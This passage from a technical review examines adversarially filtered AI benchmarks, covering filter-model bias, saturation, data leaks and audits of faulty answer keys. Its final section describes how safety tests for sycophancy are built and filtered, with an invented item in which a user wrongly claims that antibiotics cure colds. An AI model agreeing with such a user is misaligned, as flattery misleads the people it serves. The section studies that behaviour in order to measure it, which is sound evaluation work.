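These findings are compatible because a model can fail an item for two reasons. The item may be hard for most models, or it may happen to test a weakness of that particular model. Filtering keeps both kinds of item, and the first kind lowers scores for most models, while the second lowers scores for the filter model and closely related models.

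In an invented example, a pool has 200 hard items and 800 easy ones. An ordinary model fails half of the hard items and a tenth of the easy ones. The filter model fails 100 hard and 80 easy items, and the builder keeps those 180. Hard items make up more than half of the test, up from a fifth of the pool. An unrelated model of the same ability fails about 50 of the 100 hard items kept and 8 of the 80 easy ones. A related model repeats the filter model's result on half of the items and otherwise behaves like the unrelated one. A stronger model fails 20% of the hard items and 2% of the easy ones.

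| Model | Score on the pool | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 82% | 0% |
| Related model | 82% | 34% |
| Unrelated model | 82% | 68% |
| Stronger model | 94% | 88% |

Shared difficulty explains the unrelated model's drop from 82% to 68%. The further drop to 34% or 0% is the penalty for resembling the filter model. In practice the penalty is usually smaller, because most filters keep some items that the filter model can answer.

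A lower score for every model, as in CaTS-Bench, is weak evidence that a test is fair, because every model's score would fall in the example too. To detect the penalty, a builder has to compare the filter model and its relatives with unrelated models that did equally well before filtering.

### Whether several filter models help

Filtering with several unrelated models should reduce the penalty, because an item that one model fails due to its own weakness will often be easy for the others. Suppose three unrelated filter models answer the items in the example pool, and the builder keeps those that at least two of them fail. About 122 items remain, more than 80% of them hard. Each filter model scores about 26% on these items and an unrelated model 57%, so the penalty falls from 68 points to 31. If the builder kept only the items that all three fail, the filter models would score zero again.

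None of the filter-swapping studies tested this directly. Phang and colleagues suggested running AFLite with a varied group of models, or weighting items by which filters kept them. They expected this to reduce the penalty and perhaps make the rankings more stable, but to require much more computation. Ovcharov recommends using models from several companies and accepting that fewer items will remain.

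Some indirect evidence supports using a varied group of models. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. Difficulty scores from all 30 models matched the majority's view on 90% of the pairs, while scores from groups of similar-sized models matched it on 39–64%. Most questions were too easy for the large models' scores to tell them apart, and the smaller models failed too many.

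For the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models from different random starting points, and the program picked one at random for each attempt to stop writers from exploiting the weaknesses of a single model. RoBERTa models trained on the same data as these still scored only about 20% on the finished rounds, well below chance, so the writers had found weaknesses that the models shared.

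A varied group also offers little protection against a stronger model. In the invented example, the stronger model scores 88% with one filter model and 83% under the rule that at least two of three filter models must fail. Ovcharov's results suggest the same. After Haiku had filtered the law exam, models from Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba could get almost nothing more from the options alone, so adding them to the filter would probably have removed few of the items that GPT-5.6 could still answer without the question.

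## How fast later models solved the filtered benchmarks

Models that could answer most SWAG and HellaSwag questions appeared about two months after each benchmark's launch, while WinoGrande took longer to solve. BERT came within two points of the human score on SWAG, and RoBERTa closed more than three-quarters of the gap to human accuracy on HellaSwag in 67 days.

### Scores from launch to the ceiling

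The models of 2018 and 2019 first trained on thousands of a benchmark's own questions, a step called fine-tuning. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that the best score on WinoGrande rose from 59.4% with 800 training questions to 79.1% with all 41,000.

Developers later moved to few-shot testing, in which the model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and gets no further training on the benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

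| Benchmark | Date | Model | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | ESIM with ELMo | 59.2% | fine-tuned |
| SWAG | October 2018 | BERT-Large | over 86% | fine-tuned |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | fine-tuned |
| HellaSwag | July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | fine-tuned |
| HellaSwag | May 2020 | GPT-3 | 79.3% | few-shot |
| HellaSwag | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% | few-shot |
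| WinoGrande | July 2019 | RoBERTa | 79.1% | fine-tuned |
| WinoGrande | May 2020 | GPT-3 | 77.7% | few-shot |
| WinoGrande | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 87.5% | few-shot |

GPT-4 was 0.3 points behind people on HellaSwag and 6.5 points behind them on WinoGrande. Three and a half years later, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev scored 95.5% on HellaSwag and 91.4% on WinoGrande. HellaSwag scores seem to have stopped rising at about the human level, while WinoGrande scores still have a little room to rise.

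HellaSwag and WinoGrande are missing from at least one prominent comparison of leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, lists nine tests in its main index and more than a dozen retired ones, but neither of these two.

Developers of smaller models still use both benchmarks. *RedSage* (2026), which introduces a language model for cybersecurity, evaluates on them and describes HellaSwag as a test filtered to foil strong language models, which was true of the strong models of early 2019. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares small base models (models that have not yet learned to follow instructions) on HellaSwag. Their scores range from 66.5% to 81.0%, so the test still distinguishes between models of this size.

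One of those models, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 80.4%, about five points below RoBERTa's 85.2% in 2019, although RoBERTa had fewer than 400 million parameters and Qwen3.5 9B has 9 billion. RoBERTa probably scored higher because it had been trained on tens of thousands of HellaSwag items. This training may have taught it the format of the task, or how to recognise the wrong endings by the way GPT had written them. In either case, RoBERTa's score is a poor measure of how much common sense it had before that training.

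### When a test counts as saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index based on the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, or roughly how far apart they would be by chance alone. *S* is near 1 when the top five models' scores are closer together than that, and near 0 when they are much further apart. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high.

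The result depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the top five scores on a test of 10,000 items range from 94.5% to 95.5%, an effective size of 100 items gives a standard error of about 3.1 points and an index of 0.90, which puts the test in their most saturated group. Using all 10,000 items gives a standard error of 0.31 points and an index of practically zero.

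Using the full number of items instead left the benchmarks in a similar order (correlation 0.92), but fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation group. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. On a large test like HellaSwag, a one-point gap between two models can be statistically real but still be weak evidence of a difference in common sense, because it amounts to about 100 items and could come entirely from badly written ones.

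### Why SWAG fell so quickly

Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT solved SWAG by training and testing BERT-Large on versions of the benchmark with parts removed or shuffled. BERT scored 86.7% on the intact validation items and 74.8% without the openings. Shuffling the words within each ending but keeping the openings lowered its score by less than 10 points. When they removed the openings and also shuffled the endings, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model at SWAG's launch had scored on the full items.

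In that last version, BERT had neither the context nor the word order. It still picked the human-written ending in most items, using only the choice of words. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT had mainly learned to recognise stylistic differences between human and generated endings.

The experiment shows only that such clues existed, because the researchers trained a new copy of BERT for each version. The copy trained on whole items could have relied on something better, much as RoBERTa turned out to use the premises in SNLI. The amount of training data BERT needed makes that less likely. It beat the previous best model with only 64 training items, but needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. A model that already had the relevant common sense should not need so many examples of an easy task. Learning the patterns in one generator's text could well take thousands.

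BERT's training on SWAG also transferred poorly to HellaSwag. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points below its score after training on HellaSwag itself. On the how-to articles, which SWAG does not contain, it scored 28%, about chance. HellaSwag's filtering explains part of this failure, since the filter model was BERT-Large. But training on HellaSwag and testing on SWAG also lowered accuracy by 15 points, and SWAG's filtering did not use BERT.

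The clues in SWAG's endings were due to its generator as well as its style-only filter. Filtering the old endings again with BERT-Large lowered BERT's accuracy only to about 75%. Its accuracy fell below 30% only when GPT wrote the endings.

A better generator alone would not have been enough either, since SWAG's old filter barely lowered BERT-Large's accuracy on GPT's endings for the how-to articles. A hard test needed both a generator that sometimes produced convincing endings and a filter model good enough to find them.

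### The forecast of a billion hours

Zellers and colleagues forecast that a model would need a billion hours on one 2019 graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, to reach human accuracy on HellaSwag if neither algorithms nor hardware improved.

The HellaSwag paper gave a reason to expect slow progress. People seldom write down what everyone knows, so a model that learns from text rarely sees it stated directly. One wrong answer in HellaSwag advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. A model might need an enormous number of examples to learn to reject that answer from text alone, without reasoning about traffic.

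RoBERTa came within about ten points of human accuracy two months later. Its training took roughly 100,000 processor-hours on somewhat faster hardware, about a ten-thousandth of the time forecast for reaching full human accuracy. It kept BERT's basic design but was trained for longer, on about ten times as much text and with an improved procedure.

The assumption about algorithms was the first to prove wrong, when RoBERTa got far more accuracy from each hour of computing than forecast. Hardware then improved, and companies began to spend much more on it. The figure of 100,000 years is for a single processor. A cluster of 100,000 would finish in about 14 months, and AI companies now run clusters of that size with much faster chips.

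Zellers and colleagues recognized that their forecast could be wrong even if models still lacked common sense, because future models might answer correctly only by picking up on spurious patterns.

### Four explanations for rising scores

Newer models may do better on a filtered test because they have more of the ability it measures, because they are better at recognising text from an old generator, or because the test items were in their training data. Launch scores may also have been low mainly because the filter had removed the questions that one generation of models could answer. Each of these explanations would produce the rising scores in the table, so telling them apart requires comparisons in which they predict different results.

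**Recognising the generator.** This explanation fits HellaSwag well because GPT, a model from 2018, wrote all the wrong endings. Developers usually score a base model on HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the four endings, and a good language model gives a low probability to muddled text whatever the subject. In one item about excuses for unfinished homework, BERT-Large chose an ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report, apparently because it mentioned technology. A later model can reject that ending because it makes no sense, which is close to what the test is for, unlike rejecting an ending because of GPT's habitual phrasing.

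GPT, which wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, scored only 41.7% on the benchmark after fine-tuning, slightly above the 40.5% scored by BERT-Base, a model of the same size. This suggests that a model has to be better than the generator to spot the generator's wrong endings. If so, HellaSwag was bound to become easier as language models improved.

WinoGrande is a useful comparison because people wrote all its sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues had warned that a classifier might be able to tell machine-written options from human-written ones, and their method avoided this problem. Because the two tests have different chance levels, the table rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

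| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, July 2019 | 80 | 58 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 94 | 75 |
| People | 94 | 88 |

GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag, which has machine-written options, but remained well behind them on the pronoun test, which does not. This difference would be expected if HellaSwag scores rose partly because models recognised GPT's text. The experiment by Alikhani and colleagues, in which human-written distractors lowered models' scores more than people's, also suggests this. The comparison is loose, though, because questions about pronouns may be harder for language models than choosing an ending.

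Greater ability is the most natural explanation for the gain on WinoGrande between 2019 and 2023. The gain cannot come from recognising machine-generated text, and GPT-4 reached its higher score without training on the 41,000 questions that RoBERTa had used. Greater ability probably explains some of the rise on HellaSwag too, but models can often pick the right HellaSwag ending without seeing the opening, so a high score there is weaker evidence that a model understands events.

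Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the early jumps in scores. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, while SWAG was built from video captions. RoBERTa appeared only two months after HellaSwag, which left little time for the questions to spread into its training text.

There is a serious possibility that later models were trained on the benchmarks' questions and answers. The Jev evaluation used 1,267 WinoGrande questions and 10,042 HellaSwag questions, which match the sizes of the two public development sets, whose answer keys anyone can download. HellaSwag's correct endings for how-to articles are also the real next sentences from WikiHow, so a model trained on that website may recognise them even if it was never trained on the benchmark. WinoGrande doesn't have this second problem, because crowd workers wrote its sentences from scratch.

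Akhtar and colleagues looked for signs of leaks in 60 benchmarks and found that those with public test items were no more saturated than those with private ones. This is weak evidence that leaks don't matter, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Their saturation index also measures how close together the top scores are, and a leak that raised every leading model's score by 20 points could leave those distances almost unchanged. They also note that years of developing models against a fixed test can raise scores without any leak.

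A more direct check would be to write new items by the same procedure, keep them private, and test models on both the old and new items. A leak would raise scores only on the old items. If models recognised the old generator's text, they would score higher on both sets when that generator also wrote the new distractors, but the advantage would shrink if people wrote them. Greater ability should raise scores on every version.

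The model used for filtering explains why scores started so low and had so much room to rise. The same BERT that scored 86.7% on SWAG scored 47.3% on HellaSwag, although both tests ask what happens next. We would expect RoBERTa's rapid gain if much of the difficulty was specific to models at BERT's level. The study of Ukrainian law questions found the same weakness in a much newer filter.

This is compatible with the other explanations, because it doesn't specify what the stronger models used to find the answers. For SWAG, the evidence points mainly to the generator's style. For HellaSwag, RoBERTa's jump probably came from both greater skill and clues learned in fine-tuning. Later few-shot models probably gained from generally better language modelling, which includes both understanding the scene and noticing bad prose. Published scores aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

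### The case of Humanity's Last Exam

Academics wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam in 2024, and its organisers released it in January 2025. It used much stronger filter models and no generator. The filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

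That version of the multiple-choice rule comes from the appendix of the paper by Phan and colleagues. The main text instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. If one of four models correctly answers a question with five options, their average is 25%, which is better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the question fails the main text's rule but passes the appendix's. The difference can affect only the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam.

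Writers could also revise a question after a model had answered it. If the model was right but its reasoning was faulty, Phan and colleagues encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer options. This helped remove lucky guesses, but it also let writers tailor questions to the models used to test them.

| Model at launch | Accuracy | Used as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | yes |
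| Grok 2 | 3.0% | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | no |
| o1 | 8.0% | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | no |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | no |

A model that was not used to filter the questions scored highest, but another such model scored second lowest. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher than the others, whether or not they were used as filters. All the launch scores were low, but they do not clearly show that filtering lowered the filter models' scores more than those of other models.

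Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.9% without tools such as web search. Opus 4.7 came out after 2025, so the forecast was probably a little early for models working without tools. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

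*FUSE* (Lee, Ma et al., 2026) still described the exam as unsaturated in April 2026. That October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The company did not say that models had solved the original, and it may have made the change because of the quality of the questions. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the new set and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

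The scores are hard to interpret for two other reasons. Phan and colleagues removed questions after release when readers found errors or when a web search easily turned up the answer, so early and late scores may not cover exactly the same questions. They also estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answer keys in the public set. If most of those keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score nearer 85% than 100%, and a score of 46.9% is more than half of that.

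It is hard to say whether filtering made the exam last longer. The closest comparison is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions from late 2023. It was filtered by people instead of models, and contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. When GPQA launched, GPT-4 scored 39% on the wider GPQA set, where random guessing would score 25%. In September 2026, less than three years later, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because it considered the benchmark saturated.

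Scores on Humanity's Last Exam began much lower and had not clearly reached their ceiling 21 months after release. But it covers different subjects, and most of its questions require an exact answer, so guessing adds almost nothing to a model's score. Difficult subject matter and low initial scores do not guarantee that a benchmark will stay unsolved for long, either. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that tests written by experts or against models may stay useful for longer, though they add that these tests differ in age from the rest, which could explain the pattern.

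A fair comparison would track model scores on filtered and unfiltered questions from the same source. Experts could check a sample of the questions that the exam's filter models screened out, and researchers could then test each new model on both that sample and the exam to see how quickly the gap in scores closes.

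## Audits of the questions that survive filtering

Scores alone can't show whether a question is difficult or defective, so several groups have examined the surviving questions and found many faults. It is much less clear how many of these faults filtering caused, because most audits had no unfiltered questions from the same source for comparison.

### Items on which people disagree

Phang and colleagues make the best comparison in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using the individual human labels that come with SNLI and MultiNLI. Five crowd workers labelled each evaluation item, and an item entered the dataset only if at least three chose the same label, which became the answer key.

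The workers had agreed less on the items that stronger filter models kept. Items that AFLite removed in its first round had very high agreement with every filter model. Stronger filters did not consistently keep fewer items on these two datasets, so smaller test sets do not fully explain the trend. Because every filter model tended to keep items with low agreement, Phang and colleagues expected that filtering with a varied group of models would not fix the problem.

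Low agreement can have different causes. Suppose three workers label an item neutral and two label it entailment, so the key is neutral. The item may be hard, and the two workers got it wrong. It may be ambiguous, with good reasons for both labels. Or the key may be wrong because the other three missed a detail. A model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong in all three cases, but it has clearly made a mistake only in the first.

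The answer key for ambiguous items also depends on who happened to label them. If 60% of people would choose neutral and 40% entailment, most members of a five-person panel would still choose entailment about 32% of the time. A model that always gave the more popular answer would score only about 68% on such items.

Phang and colleagues therefore consider plain accuracy inadequate here. They suggest collecting more labels and testing whether models can predict how people's answers are distributed. Extra labels from careful annotators would also help distinguish hard, mislabelled and ambiguous questions. Annotators should converge on the benchmark's answer for a hard question, converge on a different answer for a mislabelled one, and stay divided on an ambiguous one.

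### Faults in HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public development set. About a third of the items come from ActivityNet's video captions and the rest from WikiHow.

Claude went through the items twice, first checking for bad grammar and nonsense. On the second pass, it judged whether the ending marked correct was the best, whether another was equally good, and whether all four were implausible. The instructions specified which ending was marked correct, so Claude did not have to solve the items itself, but this may also have made it too likely to accept a wrong answer key.

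| Fault | ActivityNet | WikiHow | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical opening | 95.7% | 12.9% | 39.7% |
| Ungrammatical correct ending | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 43.5% | 37.5% | 39.4% |
| Nonsensical wrong ending | 71.1% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Another ending as good as the correct one | 31.3% | 16.3% | 21.1% |
| Keyed ending not the best | 5.5% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| All endings implausible | 10.0% | 1.2% | 4.1% |

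One item is labeled "Roof shingle removal" and opens with a man sitting on a roof. In the ending marked correct, he starts pulling up the roofing. In the others, he wraps a pair of skis, holds a Rubik's cube, or rips off tiles. The skis and the cube are easy to reject, but ripping off tiles fits the label about as well as the official answer, so a model that chooses it loses credit for a sensible choice.

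On its first pass, Claude marked all but 4.9% of the items as faulty. That figure makes the benchmark look worse than it is because it counts nonsense in the wrong endings as a fault. Zellers and colleagues wanted wrong endings that people would find absurd. Chizhov and colleagues reply that a wrong ending should be wrong because it doesn't fit the opening, not because it makes no sense on its own. This is a good criticism of the design, but an item with nonsensical wrong endings can still have one clear answer.

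Items with several good endings are a more serious problem, though the 21.1% figure may be too high. If people chose at random between equally good endings, they would miss the keyed answer on at least half of these items and could score at most about 89% overall. People scored 90% or more in both earlier measurements, and the check in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* flagged only 8.0% of items for this fault.

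Claude's instructions may also have been too strict about implausible endings. They include a worked example, about cheerleaders whose mascot runs behind them, as a case where every ending is implausible. But the correct ending seems plausible, since the cheerleaders begin a routine in which some run with streamers while others lift their teammates for a stunt.

### Answering without the opening

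Chizhov and colleagues ran a partial-input test on ten models, eight with 1–2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. They removed the activity label and the opening, keeping the first words of the final sentence only where an ending needed them. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. When meaningless placeholder text replaced the opening, the eight smaller models gave the same answer 55–71% of the time.

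The table shows the results for two of the models, scored by the probability they gave each ending. The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the opening | 43% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer both times | 26% | 12% |
| Right only with the opening | 19% | 24% |
| Right only without the opening | 4% | 2% |
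| Different wrong answers | 7% | 3% |

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag can't accurately measure common sense, since the opening doesn't decide most answers. The 68% of answers that stayed the same without the opening are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the opening may support those same answers. Qwen's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the opening was included, so the opening did matter.

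On a quarter of the items, Llama chose the same wrong ending whether or not it was given the opening. It can't have memorised the correct answers to those items, so it was probably responding to the wording of the endings.

On 18% of the items, all ten models chose the correct ending without seeing the opening, and these items presumably contain the strongest clues. All ten were wrong on another 25%, whereas ten independent guessers would all miss only about 6%. The wording of the endings therefore leads models to the same wrong answers on many items, as one would expect from a filter that kept endings BERT-Large rated as plausible.

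Length was one of the remaining clues. The models tended to give longer endings a higher average probability per token. Llama scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

### A cleaned version of HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues used these results to select a subset called GoldenSwag, which has 1,525 items, or 15.2% of the development set. They removed 4,064 items for faulty openings and 1,975 for ungrammatical wrong endings. At later steps, they removed 583 because another ending was as good as the correct one and 510 because of differences in length. GoldenSwag still allows nonsensical wrong endings if they are grammatical. Only 27 of its items come from ActivityNet, so nearly all of them are based on how-to articles.

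The last step in building GoldenSwag was to delete 1,076 items that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the opening. This is adversarial filtering again, with the ten models as the filter. The smaller models then scored below chance on GoldenSwag without the openings, but as with Claude Haiku and the law exam, that doesn't show that a new model would find no clues.

When models saw the openings as well as the endings, the larger ones scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones scored lower. The larger models probably gained because GoldenSwag leaves out items with wrong answer keys or several good answers. The smaller ones may have lost more because it also leaves out items they could answer from the endings alone.

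### What caused HellaSwag's faults

Chizhov and colleagues blame GPT for the bad grammar in the ActivityNet openings, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings, as they note elsewhere in the paper. The filter can't have introduced the errors either, because it only swaps wrong endings. People wrote the captions, so the errors must come from the captions themselves or from how Zellers and colleagues prepared them. The 95.7% rate is so high that Claude may have been objecting to a common feature of the format. For example, many of these openings stop after the subject of a sentence, although Claude had instructions to accept that.

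The nonsense in the wrong endings comes from GPT and is more common in the longer WikiHow texts. Human validation probably made it even more common, because validation kept the wrong endings that workers liked least, and these would often be the most absurd.

Filtering is a more plausible cause of items with several good answers, because a generated ending that fits the scene is more likely to survive filtering by BERT-Large. This fault is about twice as common in the ActivityNet items, where filtering had reduced BERT-Large's accuracy to chance. But ActivityNet endings are shorter, so more of them may fit a given scene by accident. To separate the two causes, the same checker would have to judge items with randomly chosen GPT endings as well as filtered ones.

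### Noise between training runs

An item with a correct key can still be unreliable if tiny differences between models change their answers. To look for this effect, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, compared eight copies of a 410-million-parameter language model at ten points during training. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

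An item is noisy if some copies answer it correctly and others don't. Some of this variation is a mathematical consequence of average accuracy, since right-or-wrong results vary most when a model is right half the time. The small model was much closer to 50% on HellaSwag than on MMLU. To correct for this, Haupt and colleagues calculated

$$Z_i=\frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}},$$

where σ̂ᵢ is the standard deviation of the results on item *i* across seeds and p̂ᵢ is the average accuracy on that item. The table gives the median for each benchmark. The margin is the gap in log-probability per character between the correct answer and the closest wrong one, on items the model got right.

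| Benchmark | Noise after correction (*Z*) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.615 | 0.003 |
| PIQA | 0.475 | 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| MathQA | 0.219 | 0.097 |
| MMLU | 0.198 | 0.404 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.195 | 0.331 |

The three noisiest benchmarks are HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, which Haupt and colleagues class as adversarially constructed. HellaSwag's noise after correction is about three times MMLU's. Haupt and colleagues suggest that filtering leaves wrong answers to which a model assigns almost as much probability as the right one, so a small change in these probabilities can change its answer.

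The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. On MMLU, items with narrower margins tend to be noisier (correlation −0.57), but on HellaSwag the correlation is only −0.08. Haupt and colleagues think this is because filtering made nearly all of HellaSwag's margins narrow, so they no longer distinguish one item from another. But the correlation would also be weak if the margins had little to do with HellaSwag's noise.

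Comparing margins between benchmarks is also risky because the measure divides by the number of characters. HellaSwag's endings are one or two sentences long, so a large difference in total probability can look small per character.

MMLU may also look unusually stable because it was too hard for this model. The median item had an accuracy of only 16%, so most copies kept getting it wrong. Haupt and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for much larger models. The noise of individual items also partly averages out in a score based on thousands of them. A direct test of the mechanism would compare HellaSwag's noise before and after filtering.

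### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Filtering tends to concentrate wrong answer keys, so they are a particular risk in Humanity's Last Exam. Will Yeadon and colleagues needed reliable keys for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well models can check each other's reasoning. They started with 228 questions in physics and related fields and kept 99 after removing those that had images, were multiple-choice or did not need several steps of reasoning.

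Of these, 16 had faulty official answers, which the team reported to the exam's organisers. With so few questions, the error rate for similar questions could plausibly be from 10% to 25%. The rate may be different for the rest of the exam, since this was not a random sample.

Yeadon and colleagues also dropped 11 questions while labelling models' solutions. Some were ill-posed, including three set in invented universes whose rules were too loose to determine an answer. Another, about metal fatigue, required a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard.

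The main study kept 79 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them. A model that solved all 79 would have scored only 82% against the original answers.

Other audits suggest that the problem extends beyond physics. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues cite that audit in their paper on the exam and estimate a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement with the public answer keys. They also held a public review after the exam's release to collect corrections.

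In the broadest audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its reference solution, and several models attempted every question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
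|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The nearly three-quarters of exam questions that weren't accepted unchanged don't necessarily have wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and their list of defects includes missing conditions and formatting errors as well as wrong answer keys. They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers reliably, so questions from other fields could remain uncertain without containing an error.

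The effect on scores gives a better estimate of the number of serious errors. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average after the revisions, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up between 18% and 33% of the test.

Part of the gain may have other causes, though. Adding a missing condition can make a question easier as well as clearer. Models also helped check the questions and propose repairs, so some new answer keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, even though human experts made the final decisions.

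Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions or keys. This complicates Phan and colleagues' original finding that models were often confident when they got the exam's questions wrong, which they took as a sign that models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Some of those confident answers were probably right, but the gap between confidence and accuracy at launch was so large that much of it would remain even if a third of the keys were wrong.

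None of these audits can show how much filtering raised the error rate. That would require checking the questions that the filter models answered correctly, which never reached expert review. Graduate-level questions are hard to write, so some would have contained errors even without a filter. Chizhov and colleagues cite a finding that at least 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contain serious errors. GSM8K was not filtered against a model, but its problems are much simpler than graduate-level questions, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

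### What human checks repair

Human checks after filtering can repair some of the damage. HellaSwag's validation removed much of the ambiguity in the ActivityNet items, but grammatical errors could survive because the workers chose between endings and did not edit them. Validation also favoured wrong endings that people found absurd, which made it easier for models to answer without the opening.

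Experts reviewed the questions in Humanity's Last Exam after filtering, but the first round of review mainly helped authors write precise questions with definite answers. Reviewers did not have to check long solutions in full, so they were more likely to notice vague wording than a mistake deep in a derivation.

Checks made before filtering offer less protection than checks made afterwards, because the filter can concentrate the errors they miss. Crowd workers approved WinoGrande's questions before AFLite selected among them, and the labels in filtered SNLI also predate the filtering. Checking again after filtering would take less work than the first check, since WinoGrande's reviewers would have had about 12,000 questions to review instead of 47,000. If the reviewers also received a sample of the deleted questions, without being told which ones had been deleted, the builders could measure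 how much filtering had raised the error rate.

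## Safety tests written by models and filtered by confidence

Some safety tests also use a model to choose their questions, but they keep the ones the model gets right. A safety test measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it flatters users, reveals private information or helps with harmful requests. Writing thousands of situations that might bring out that behaviour by hand is slow, so many test builders have a language model write them. A filter model then judges whether each item fits its purpose, and the builders keep the items it is confident are suitable.

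### How confidence filtering works

Suppose a builder wants to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. In one item, a user mentions twenty years of experience as a nurse and says that antibiotics cure colds. The item offers two replies, one that agrees and one that politely corrects the user. The generator has marked the agreeing reply as sycophantic, which is the item's intended label. The filter model sees the item without this label and must choose the sycophantic reply.

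A language model computes a numerical score *z* for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. With *K* possible answers, the model's confidence in the intended label *y* is

$$p(y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}.$$

The builder keeps the item if *p*(*y*) reaches a chosen threshold. If the agreeing reply scores 2 and the correcting one scores 0, the filter model's confidence is 0.88, so the item would pass a threshold of 0.8 but not 0.9. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) applies this calculation to course questions written by Phi-2, a small language model, and removes those that Phi-2 is unsure how to answer.

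Other recent pipelines filter on a model's rating or verdict instead of a probability, which is a coarser version of the same selection. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) used ratings to build tests of 18 behaviours and attitudes, including several kinds of sycophancy. Several models wrote short passages, each with a blank that the tested model fills with one of five options spanning the behaviour's scale. Each passage also has three unrelated blanks, which make its purpose less obvious.

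Other language models then rated how well each item measures the behaviour, and an item stayed if its average rating reached a threshold. An item automatically got the lowest rating if it named the behaviour. Each finished test has 118 to 258 items.

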